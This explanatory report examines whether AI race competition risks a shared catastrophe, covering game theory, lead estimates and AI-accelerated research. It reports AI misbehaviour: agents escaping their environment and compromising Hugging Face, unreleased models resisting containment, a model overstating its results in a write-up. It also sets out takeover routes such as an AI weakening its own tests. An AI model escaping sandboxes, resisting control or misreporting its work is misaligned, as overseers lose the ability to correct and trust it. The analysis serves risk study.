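# AI competition and the risk that one winner's mistake harms everyone

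## What is the argument, and how does AI differ from an ordinary contest?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could change the world economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. Companies in several countries are competing to build it, and governments are following the competition closely, especially those of the United States and China. A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time.

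In most contests, a competitor who makes a serious mistake loses and the others carry on. Many people who study AI, along with several heads of frontier developers, think the AI race may work differently. The first to succeed could gain nearly everything, but an error in the winner's system could ruin the winner and the losers alike. Rivals who believed this would have a selfish reason to cooperate.

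Much of the literature concerns a narrower target, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most or all cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The reasoning has the same structure for both.

### The argument step by step

1. The first developer to build transformative AI gains far more than the rest.
2. A mistake in its system could harm everyone, perhaps irreversibly.
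3. Racing makes that mistake likelier.
4. Cooperation makes the mistake less likely, and developers can achieve it.
5. Therefore developers should cooperate.

Premise 1 has stronger and weaker versions. In the strongest, the first developer gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning, though it opposes the race that this reasoning is usually used to justify. On this reasoning, AGI could automate most or all labour, large groups of AGI systems could speed up economic and technological progress, and economic and technological superiority would lead to military superiority. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists more modest advantages, including influence over standards, access to new markets and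 strategic leverage.

Premise 2 concerns an errant system, meaning an AI system (including all running copies of one model) that acts against its developer's intentions. A developer might specify the wrong goals, or specify the right ones but get a system that learned something else. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds that even a harmless-looking unintended goal could lead a very capable system to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. The feared result is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system. The premise includes the word "irreversibly" because engineers can study an ordinary accident and try again, but here they might get no second attempt. A shared catastrophe is a disaster that harms every competitor, whoever caused it.

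The case for premise 3 is that tests and precautions take time that a developer in a hurry does not have. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which each competitor raises its chance of winning by cutting safety, which pushes its rivals to cut theirs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that this pressure may be strongest on whoever is behind. Simplified games are weak evidence about real companies, but Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the real case of the Boeing 737 Max. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, the company hid the plane's limitations, and people died as a result.

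Premise 4 contains two claims, and people who accept the first often doubt the second. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes two heads of frontier developers speaking at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

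### Two claims that people often merge

"The winner gets everything" is a claim about who collects the prize, while "everyone shares the loss" is a claim about who is harmed by failure. Either can be true without the other.

The race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) is an example of a winner-takes-all contest, meaning that the first to succeed gets nearly the whole prize and the others almost nothing, in which the loss is private. Two companies advance along a track in rounds. A safe step costs something and brings one unit of progress, while an unsafe step brings one and a half units and adds to the company's own risk of a setback. The race ends after a number of rounds that the players cannot foresee, and the company in front takes the prize. Chance then decides whether the setback strikes. It can strike only the winner, or both companies if they tie, and it wipes out everything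 that company earned. The loser gets no share of the prize but keeps its earlier earnings, however reckless it was, so it has no reason to care how careful the winner was.

If rivals instead copied each breakthrough within months, and the profits spread across a dozen companies and their customers, nobody would gain much by coming first. But a system that went wrong at any one of those companies could still harm them all.

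In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a formal paper about states and superintelligence, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) measure the winner's advantage separately from the harm an uncontrolled system would cause. They place the advantage on a scale from zero (coming first brings no advantage) to one (winner-takes-all). They treat the harm as public, meaning that it threatens the developer and its rival alike, and they let it exceed the value of a safe win, since the collapse of civilisation could outweigh any strategic gain.

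The two claims also give developers opposite incentives. A bigger prize for coming first makes racing more tempting, while a bigger shared loss gives even a purely selfish developer a reason to hold back and to want its rivals to be careful too. Premise 1, that AI is winner-takes-all, is therefore by itself a reason to hurry. It does not support the conclusion that developers should cooperate, but it explains why cooperation will not happen by itself.

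The claims are logically independent but hard to separate in practice. Katzke and Futerman observe that people who urge a race to superintelligence expect it to overpower the armed forces of any great power. If control failed, a system with that ability would also endanger the state that built it. They further argue that such a decisive lead would require very fast gains in capability, which would leave little time to work out how to control the system. This is a strong reply to anyone who holds the strongest version of premise 1, but it has little force against a company that expects only a large share of the software market.

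### Who gains and who pays

| Contest | Who gains from success | Who pays for a serious mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The winner | The player who blunders; the opponent benefits |
| Patent race | The first inventor | The firm whose research fails; its rivals carry on |
| Product market | The better seller and its customers | The seller, and sometimes its customers; rivals pick up the trade |
| Classic arms race | The side that gets ahead, if either does | The side that falls behind; both pay for the weapons |
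| AI race, if premises 1 and 2 hold | Mainly the first developer | Everyone, including rivals that took care |

Boeing's mistake harmed passengers, so harm to bystanders is not new. The last row differs because the mistake also harms *competitors*. A chess player has no reason to warn an opponent of a blunder, and a drug company loses nothing when a rival's compound fails. Economists have built their models of innovation around contests of this kind. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, trace a literature going back to 1979 in which firms pre-empt, overtake or discourage one another. They say their own model differs because research creates a common risk of disaster.

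The arms race fits its row least well, since a nuclear war would ruin both sides. The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* deals with this by treating building nuclear weapons and using them as separate games, since a country can build a bomb and never fire it. Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted at length in the essay, thinks the two can't be separated for AI. He writes that, in the view of those who fear AI, making the system and "firing" it are the same action. An arms race therefore ends in catastrophe only if somebody also uses the weapons, deliberately or by blunder, whereas in the AI race successfully building the system could be enough. Ash, however, concludes that deterrence cannot work and nobody can safely stop.

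### Equilibrium, prisoner's dilemma and assurance game

Whether rivals act on a shared danger depends partly on what each expects the others to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices like these, and three of its terms appear in the dispute about AI.

Roussel and colleagues explain equilibrium with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. If both are at the same shop, neither gains by going to the other shop alone. Meeting at either shop is therefore an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. A game can have several equilibria, and the players may not like the one they reach.

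The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects who are interrogated separately and who each do better by betraying the other. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, as Abraham and colleagues recount. Two shops on the same street can face a milder form of it. If one opens on Sundays while the other stays shut, it takes the other's customers. If both open, each sells in seven days what it used to sell in six. Each shop does better by opening whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to open, even though both would be better off keeping their day of rest.

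In an assurance game, the players prefer to cooperate if they expect each other to cooperate. Suppose two flatmates want to move a heavy wardrobe upstairs. Each is glad to lift if the other does, but neither will try it alone. Lifting together is an equilibrium, and so is leaving the wardrobe in the hall, though both would rather have it upstairs. Writers on AI also call this game a "stag hunt" or "trust dilemma", and some call it a coordination game.

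The two situations need different kinds of agreement. Each shopkeeper gains by breaking a promise to close on Sundays, so the promise is unlikely to hold without a penalty. The flatmates need only confidence in each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that people who favour racing usually see AI as the shopkeepers' problem, while Katzke and Futerman think it is the flatmates'. A large enough shared catastrophe could turn the shopkeepers' problem into the flatmates', but working out how large requires formal models.

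### Katja Grace and the crowd on thin ice

Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts about the future of their field, published an early popular statement of the case in Time. *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) starts from a survey of more than 550 AI researchers. Nearly half of them gave at least a 10 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. Grace disputes a common reply to such fears, that if a careful laboratory pauses, a reckless one will determine everyone's future.

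Grace traced this reply to an analogy with the classic arms race, in which two sides spend more and more on weapons, neither gains on the other, and both end up poorer. But a side that stopped would lose, so both keep going. In theory, one side could at least get ahead and win such a race. With AI, she wrote, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", in which case a side can lose by rushing.

She proposed a different comparison, in which a crowd is standing on thin ice with abundant riches on the far shore. They could all get across by stepping carefully. One of them reasons that sprinting might break the ice and drop everybody in the water, but that Bob might sprint, and he can surely do it more carefully than Bob.

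The comparison conveys premise 2 very well and shows how distrust alone can make people run. But it leaves out premise 1. There are enough riches for the whole crowd, so the sprinter gains nothing by arriving first and runs only because he fears Bob. If the shore held a single chest of gold, the temptation to run would be much harder to resist. Grace allowed for this in the same article, listing factors that could change the game, including whether coming second means a small loss or a major disaster, how much safer a slower pace would be, and how far one party's precautions protect the rest. She also warned that the players' interests can differ from everybody else's. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a great deal.

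A few months earlier, Grace (2022) had worked through the underlying games in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, varying only the chance that building powerful AI destroys everything. When that chance is very low, the players are in an arms race, and each builds regardless of what the other does. When destruction is nearly certain, nobody has a reason to build, whatever their rivals do, and good information may be enough to stop them all. In a range between these extremes, each player wants to do whatever the other does, which makes it an assurance game.

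The haste of AI companies is evidence of what they believe their incentives to be, and they could be wrong about that. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) responded to the objection that the companies are plainly racing. She argued that people can play chess fiercely where all the prizes are for checkers, and it still won't be a chess tournament in the sense that matters. She imagined rival cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each trying to get the contents before its enemies do, without knowing whether a given horse holds treasure or enemy agents.

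### Where the main objections strike

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt premise 1, because building AGI first might not let the winner dominate the losers. Premise 2 is false if a single errant system cannot cause worldwide harm, and it is weaker if, as Abraham and colleagues allow, one country can shift the risks of an uncontrolled system onto others. Some supporters of racing dispute premise 3. They argue that research on making AI behave as intended depends on having the most capable models, both to study and to use as researchers, so a slower race would also slow safety work.

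Premise 4, that cooperation is achievable, draws the most criticism. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects any arms-control deal on superintelligence to be extremely unstable while the race is tight, because a party could break out of it too easily. Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that coordination is structurally harder for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because compliance is harder to verify and new competitors can enter more cheaply. Amid the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, Martin wrote in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the industry's competing incentives could make one unlikely.

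Other objections concern the argument's inferences rather than its premises. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race however large the shared catastrophe is, so a common loss would not lead to restraint. People who expect a reckless rival to continue regardless reject the final step and conclude that the most careful developer should try to win the race. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who object to governments enforcing the conclusion, because intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

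## Would the first developer of transformative AI take everything?

To "take everything" could mean to dominate a market, to gain a decisive strategic advantage over other states, or to keep that advantage permanently. A company that dominates a market still obeys courts and pays taxes, and it can lose its customers to a better product. A decisive strategic advantage is a far higher standard. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an advantage large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Keeping such an advantage permanently would be harder still. The United States had an extraordinary military lead as the only country with nuclear weapons, but it lasted only four years, from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

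Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI competition can be called a race only if the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage. They reason that a race needs a finishing line, so there is no such thing as a GDP race. Without that advantage, the winner could not dominate the other countries, at least if they acted together, and the others might eventually catch up.

### How a short lead could become a long one

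Bostrom's original case for a single winner depended on how fast AI improves. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, a project that is a few months ahead will finish that transition before any other project begins it. If the transition takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and a lead of a few months will hardly matter.

The usual reason to expect a fast passage is that AI could do AI research:

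1. A developer builds a model that can do much of the work of its own researchers, such as writing code and running experiments.
2. It runs thousands of copies, which gives it a larger research staff without hiring anyone.
3. The copies help to build a better model, which is also a better researcher.
4. A rival that lacks the first model still works at the old pace, and falls further behind every month.

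Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement, and a very rapid version of it an intelligence explosion. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the feedback had started across the industry, and that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026.

Suppose the leader's research speeds up tenfold, and its nearest rival needs another six months to reach the same point. In those six months the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in five years. The gap is the rival's delay multiplied by the speed-up. Once the rival also speeds up tenfold, the gap stops growing but does not close. If the rival never speeds up, it falls another nine years behind each year.

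All this assumes that rivals cannot copy, steal or otherwise catch up. If they could reproduce each of the leader's advances one month after it was made, the leader would never be ahead by more than ten months of progress at the old pace. The lead therefore depends on how long rivals need to copy an advance, which may be much less time than they would need to make it themselves.

A common guess is that advanced AI would make technological progress ten times faster. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if developers keep scaling AI without a collective agreement to slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes them alongside a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of participants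 gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These forecasts are about technology in general, though, and sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

The speed-up may not be constant. Whether it keeps growing depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Suppose every new generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months to build. If each generation needs one and a half times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. A developer with a six-month lead is then half a generation ahead when it completes its first generation, and nearly two generations ahead when it completes its sixth. But if each generation needs three times as much research, the second takes 18 months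 and the third takes 27, and by the time the leader completes the third, its six-month lead is less than a quarter of a generation. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a key uncertainty.

The outcome also depends on what the AI is improving. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and MacAskill, writing for Forethought in 2025, distinguished three kinds of feedback, in which AI improves software, improves chips or increases chip production. Software feedback could run quickly inside one company's data centres, perhaps without outsiders noticing. Feedback that depends on new factories would take longer and would give suppliers in several countries some say over who benefits.

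Forethought has also considered whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world without fighting. Two economies that both grow at 3 percent a year keep the same relative size, but a larger economy could outgrow a smaller one if its size made it grow faster, as could happen if AI workers build more AI workers. For example, a country with twice its rival's output might grow by 20 percent a year while the rival grew by 10 percent, and the ratio between their outputs would increase every year. As with the six-month lead, this result depends on the rival being unable to buy or copy what the leader has.

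### How far ahead are the leaders?

At the end of 2026 the best public models were close in ability. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines the results of many standard tests into an Intelligence Index. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index only at its maximum setting. At a more reasonable setting, the top models tied at 62 points.

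The gap to the best Chinese model was larger. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, limit how long the rest of the world has to wait for what the leaders have. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached a given score to when the weights of an open model with the same score became public. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared in the 29 days since.

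Other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks it on its own capabilities index. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) pools 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

| Source | What it compares with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, on December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on the same day | 177 days |
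| Epoch AI | The best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The private benchmarks may be the better guide, since a developer can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions it has already seen. If so, the true lag is about twice what the public scores imply. The estimates differ even about the past. *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, but on Raschka's measure R1 was 130 days behind and Meta's earlier Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind.

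Governments and companies can also lengthen the lag. Chinese developers have been renting advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the United States has tightened its rules on the practice. American companies are getting better at blocking distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's. Tom's Hardware reported that the two measures together could leave Chinese models nine months behind. A September estimate had put open-weight models three to six months behind.

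Falling prices make it harder for a developer to keep profiting from a lead. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later another OpenAI model did equally well for 0.04 cents. Prices fall fastest when a model first reaches a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, compared with less than fivefold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. However, lower prices alone don't prove that rivals have caught up, since OpenAI made both o3 and the cheaper model that matched its score.

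All these comparisons use public models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The two companies may therefore be further ahead of everyone else than any published index shows. But because *both* have such models, the report is poor evidence that either could leave the other behind.

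### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

A lead of a few months becomes dangerous to rivals only if the speed-up is large. The most direct measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one, as The Indian Express (2026) reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

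The figure is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers, which implies that it thinks rivals could copy what they learned.

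Anthropic's employees gave a much higher number, saying in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

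At twice the old pace, a six-month lead amounts to one year of progress instead of five. Epoch AI's average lag of four months would amount to eight months. These leads are useful to a company, but they are much smaller than the five-year gap in the tenfold example.

Inventing new methods seems harder for AI than assisting the people who invent them. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to devise a better way to train a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain after the evaluators corrected for its slower training and excluded gains from rerunning nearly identical experiments. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement,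 although it implied otherwise in its write-up. Two newer models still could not fully match the human technique, even though it was probably in their training data.

One task is a small sample, and the models in it were weaker than those the companies now use internally. Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress exceptionally fast. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), noted that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the underlying rate had not changed, but not once the internal models are counted. He extrapolated from the report to full recursive self-improvement in perhaps less than a year. That is possible, but it extends a short and partly redacted trend into the kind of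 research on which Owen and Bye found AI weakest.

### Would a long lead bring domination?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a developer who pulled several years ahead could dominate everyone else. They describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. There may be no level at which the leader could overpower a rival just one level below, though people who favour racing seem to imagine one. A leader on level 30 might be able to dominate a rival on level 15 but not one on level 29. In that case the leader would need a very large gap, and they give several reasons why one would be hard to open.

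Followers in AI development have an easier task than the leader. If each further gain takes more computing power and data than the last, the leader must spend more and more to advance, while followers can distil its models. Rivals can also steal the models. Most observers place AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level scale of security, where only the top level holds off a determined effort by a well-resourced state. A state that could neither copy nor steal the models might turn to sabotage or, in the extreme, launch a missile strike on a data centre.

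The first developer would also have to turn its lead in AI into military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 study of earlier general-purpose technologies by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends largely on having great numbers of weapons such as drones, and robots are not yet good enough to build them at the necessary speed. The hardest target is a rival's nuclear deterrent. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find hidden submarines and missile launchers, or enable missile defences to stop every incoming missile. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence were behind them.

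Someone who expects an intelligence explosion has a good reply to much of this. A thief gets the model as it stood on the day of the theft, and then needs enough chips to use it as intensively as the leader does. If getting those chips takes three months while the leader works at ten times the old pace, the thief is still behind by what used to be two and a half years of work. Distillation requires access to the model, and a leader can keep its best model to itself. The leader could also use its AI to strengthen its security. A government considering sabotage would have to risk war over a danger it might not recognise until too late. A leader that climbs a rung every few weeks could plausibly open a gap of 15 rungs.

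Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer, much as Katzke and Futerman do, that such fast progress makes loss of control more likely, and that a developer that has lost control of its systems can't use them to dominate others. Axios's reporting on the unreleased models gives this argument some support. Mills's sources said the models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

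Still, this answer only lowers the chance that a leader will dominate the world. It does not show that a leader who kept control would fail to do so, and a developer who trusts its own safety methods could accept the argument and keep racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim only a modest reduction in the value of winning. In their illustrative scores, the payoff from racing alone falls from four to three, the same as when nobody races. That is enough to change the game, because a developer no longer gains by racing if its rival holds back.

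### What the first developer could expect to win

The evidence best supports the view that the first developer would gain a valuable but short commercial lead. It does not support a winner-takes-all outcome even in the market, where several companies offer similar abilities and cheaper versions follow within months. Benchmarks do not measure sales, so one company might still dominate through its chip supply or its hold on customers, but being first would not be enough.

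The leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage if several conditions held together. Research would have to speed up by much more than METR measured, copying would have to stay slow, and the leader would have to keep control of its systems and turn its lead into usable power before anyone stopped it. Evidence from 2026 makes such a speedup more plausible than it was a year earlier, but there is little evidence from that year on whether the leader could turn its lead into power in time.

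Permanent domination has the least support. Bostrom used "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making authority at the top. To last, such an authority would have to avoid internal splits and keep control of each new generation of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that a catastrophe could come long after the first AGI. Permanent domination is hard to dismiss, because a ruler with obedient AI might not need the cooperation of the soldiers and officials on whom past rulers depended, but no measurement of current models can test the possibility.

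People could race even if none of this were true. A government that sees even a one-in-ten chance of permanent subjection to a rival may think almost any haste worthwhile, and its haste then gives the rival the same reason to hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that belief in a race could become self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's summary of the stakes: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They add that fear of a rival's first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

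Better measurements may not help much. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026), Zilan Qian observed that Americans kept describing China as catching up, or even winning, during a year when evaluations consistently showed its models behind. When she visited Washington, several people told her that the United States could worry less about slowing down once it was further ahead, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead would be enough.

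## How could one errant AI system do harm on a world scale?

A developer's mistake gives its rivals a selfish reason to cooperate only if the damage can reach them. Worldwide harm could take three very different forms. The first is severe disruption, in which power grids, banks or hospitals fail in many countries and people may die, but society recovers. The second is a loss of control over AI, which might kill no one but could be permanent. The third is human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for severe disruption does not establish that anything worse would follow. They also consider a fourth possibility, a collapse in which some people survive but civilisation can never recover.

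### The chain of conditions

For an errant system to do such harm through its own actions, five things would normally have to be true:

1. The system pursues something its developer did not intend.
2. It is capable enough in at least one route to mass harm.
3. It has the access it needs, whether to networks, money, laboratories or people who will act on its advice.
4. It persists despite attempts to stop it.
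5. The wider response fails, and the damage spreads faster than people can contain it.

An AI system could pursue an unintended goal without hating anyone or being conscious. A system working to finish a task might treat an interruption as an obstacle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a system's capability to undermine human control from its propensity to use that capability harmfully, since a system could have one without the other.

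An AI system's capabilities can be narrow. A system that was mediocre at most work could still do great damage if it were excellent at breaking into computers. For the same reason, a high score on a mathematics test is weak evidence that a system could carry out a long plan against people resisting it.

How much access an AI model has depends mostly on how people deploy it. The same model may be harmless in a sealed test and dangerous once it can move a company's money. Restricting access helps only if the model can't get around the restrictions. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face.

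An errant AI system can persist through ordinary arrangements, such as scheduled tasks or a hospital's dependence on a service. Switching off a model in one data centre is simple, but it is much harder if copies are running in unknown places or if the shutdown would also halt something essential. The wider response includes emergency repairs, government action and perhaps other AI systems that could contain the errant one. A country might have all the engineers and equipment it needs and still fail to coordinate them.

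Official assessments in 2026 did not find that AI systems could yet cause a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, described early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level needed to cause one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reached the same view in August and added that evidence for such capabilities was growing. In October, a review of the available tests, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rated the plausibility of loss-of-control scenarios as weak. It attributed the rating to immature evaluation methods and cautioned against treating it as a finding of low risk. None of these assessments establishes whether the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI have not released could cause a loss of control.

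### Three routes to mass harm

A cyberattack on infrastructure could spread because essential services rely on one another. Electricity keeps communications running, and communications support food deliveries, hospitals and emergency services. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues showed in a 2010 model that failures can cascade between linked networks, which makes the networks more fragile than they would be separately. A failure can also delay its own repair, for example when engineers cannot coordinate because the phones are down. But a backup generator or an alternative supplier can stop a cascade. The most likely result of a successful attack is a very costly disruption, with a death toll that depends on how long it lasts.

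Help with biological weapons could lead to far more deaths, because a disease can keep spreading after the attack is over. An AI system would need automated laboratories or people to do the physical work, and those people might be terrorists who had asked for its help. The system would still be errant if its developer had meant it to refuse, but fewer conditions would have to be met, since the terrorists would supply the harmful goal and the persistence.

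People would lose control most directly if an AI system gained power over AI development and other institutions. A system that did most of a developer's research could pass an unintended goal on to its successors, or weaken the tests that should have revealed it, and there might be no disaster to alert anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a gradual version, in which people hand over one important decision after another until they can't realistically take them back. People who delegate decisions to a system still have control of it as long as they can replace it.

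Running many copies of a model would make all these routes more dangerous. The copies share the model's flaws, so apparently separate organisations can have failures at the same time. However, each copy needs computing power and permissions, and a million copies would not automatically work well as a team.

### How likely is the whole chain?

Modest disagreements about how likely each condition is produce large disagreements about how likely all five are to hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a 50 percent chance, the chance that all five hold is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance, it is about 33 percent.

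The conditions are probably not independent. Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes vastly more capable than people, and that each condition has a 90 percent chance of holding if it does and a 10 percent chance if it does not. Averaged over the two futures, each condition has a 50 percent chance, but the chance that all five hold is about 30 percent. This is roughly ten times the result of multiplying the five 50 percent chances, because the conditions tend to hold or fail together. Such a correlation is plausible, since a more capable system would be better at gaining access, surviving attempts to stop it and defeating the response. Competition could also weaken several safeguards at once.

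Meeting one condition could also make others less likely. If a system caused visible trouble early on, governments might restrict access and prepare a better response. If five conditions each have a 50 percent chance, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from zero to 50 percent, depending on how they are correlated.

A sounder method is to estimate each step assuming all the earlier ones have happened. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this for the period up to 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as research or strategy, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

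| Step, if the earlier ones have happened | Carlsmith's estimate | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
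| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The outcome destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

On these figures, a trillion-dollar disruption is about two and a half times as likely as permanent disempowerment. Extinction is not a step in the argument.

Carlsmith asked readers to put very little weight on the exact numbers. When he tried low and high values for each step, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent. If such systems already exist and companies have strong reasons to build them, his other figures imply a probability of about 10 percent.

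He also explained why a product of this kind can be too low. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so dividing an argument into more steps tends to reduce the result. They may also underestimate how much the truth of one step should change their view of the next. And the catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps did not.

Sienicki and Sienicki object to calculating risk by multiplying factors such as access and persistence. A single brief action could do lasting damage, so a score of zero for persistence should not reduce the whole risk to zero. They prefer to separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that it proves permanent. For example, if a catastrophe had a 10 percent chance, and one catastrophe in 20 allowed no recovery, the risk of permanent disaster by that path would be 0.5 percent. The total risk would also include any chance of losing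 control gradually, without a catastrophe.

### Earlier errors that spread

The early internet had an accident of this general kind in November 1988. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that he meant to spread quietly from computer to computer. The program checked whether a machine already held a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, in case an administrator had faked the answer. This happened so often that copies piled up until machines became unusable. A common but rough estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 computers, a tenth of those online. A friend of Morris's sent out instructions for stopping it, but the clogged network delayed the message. The damage was limited because the worm could infect only certain types of machine, destroyed no files and had no way to change its methods. Programmers at several universities analyzed it and had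 fixes ready within days.

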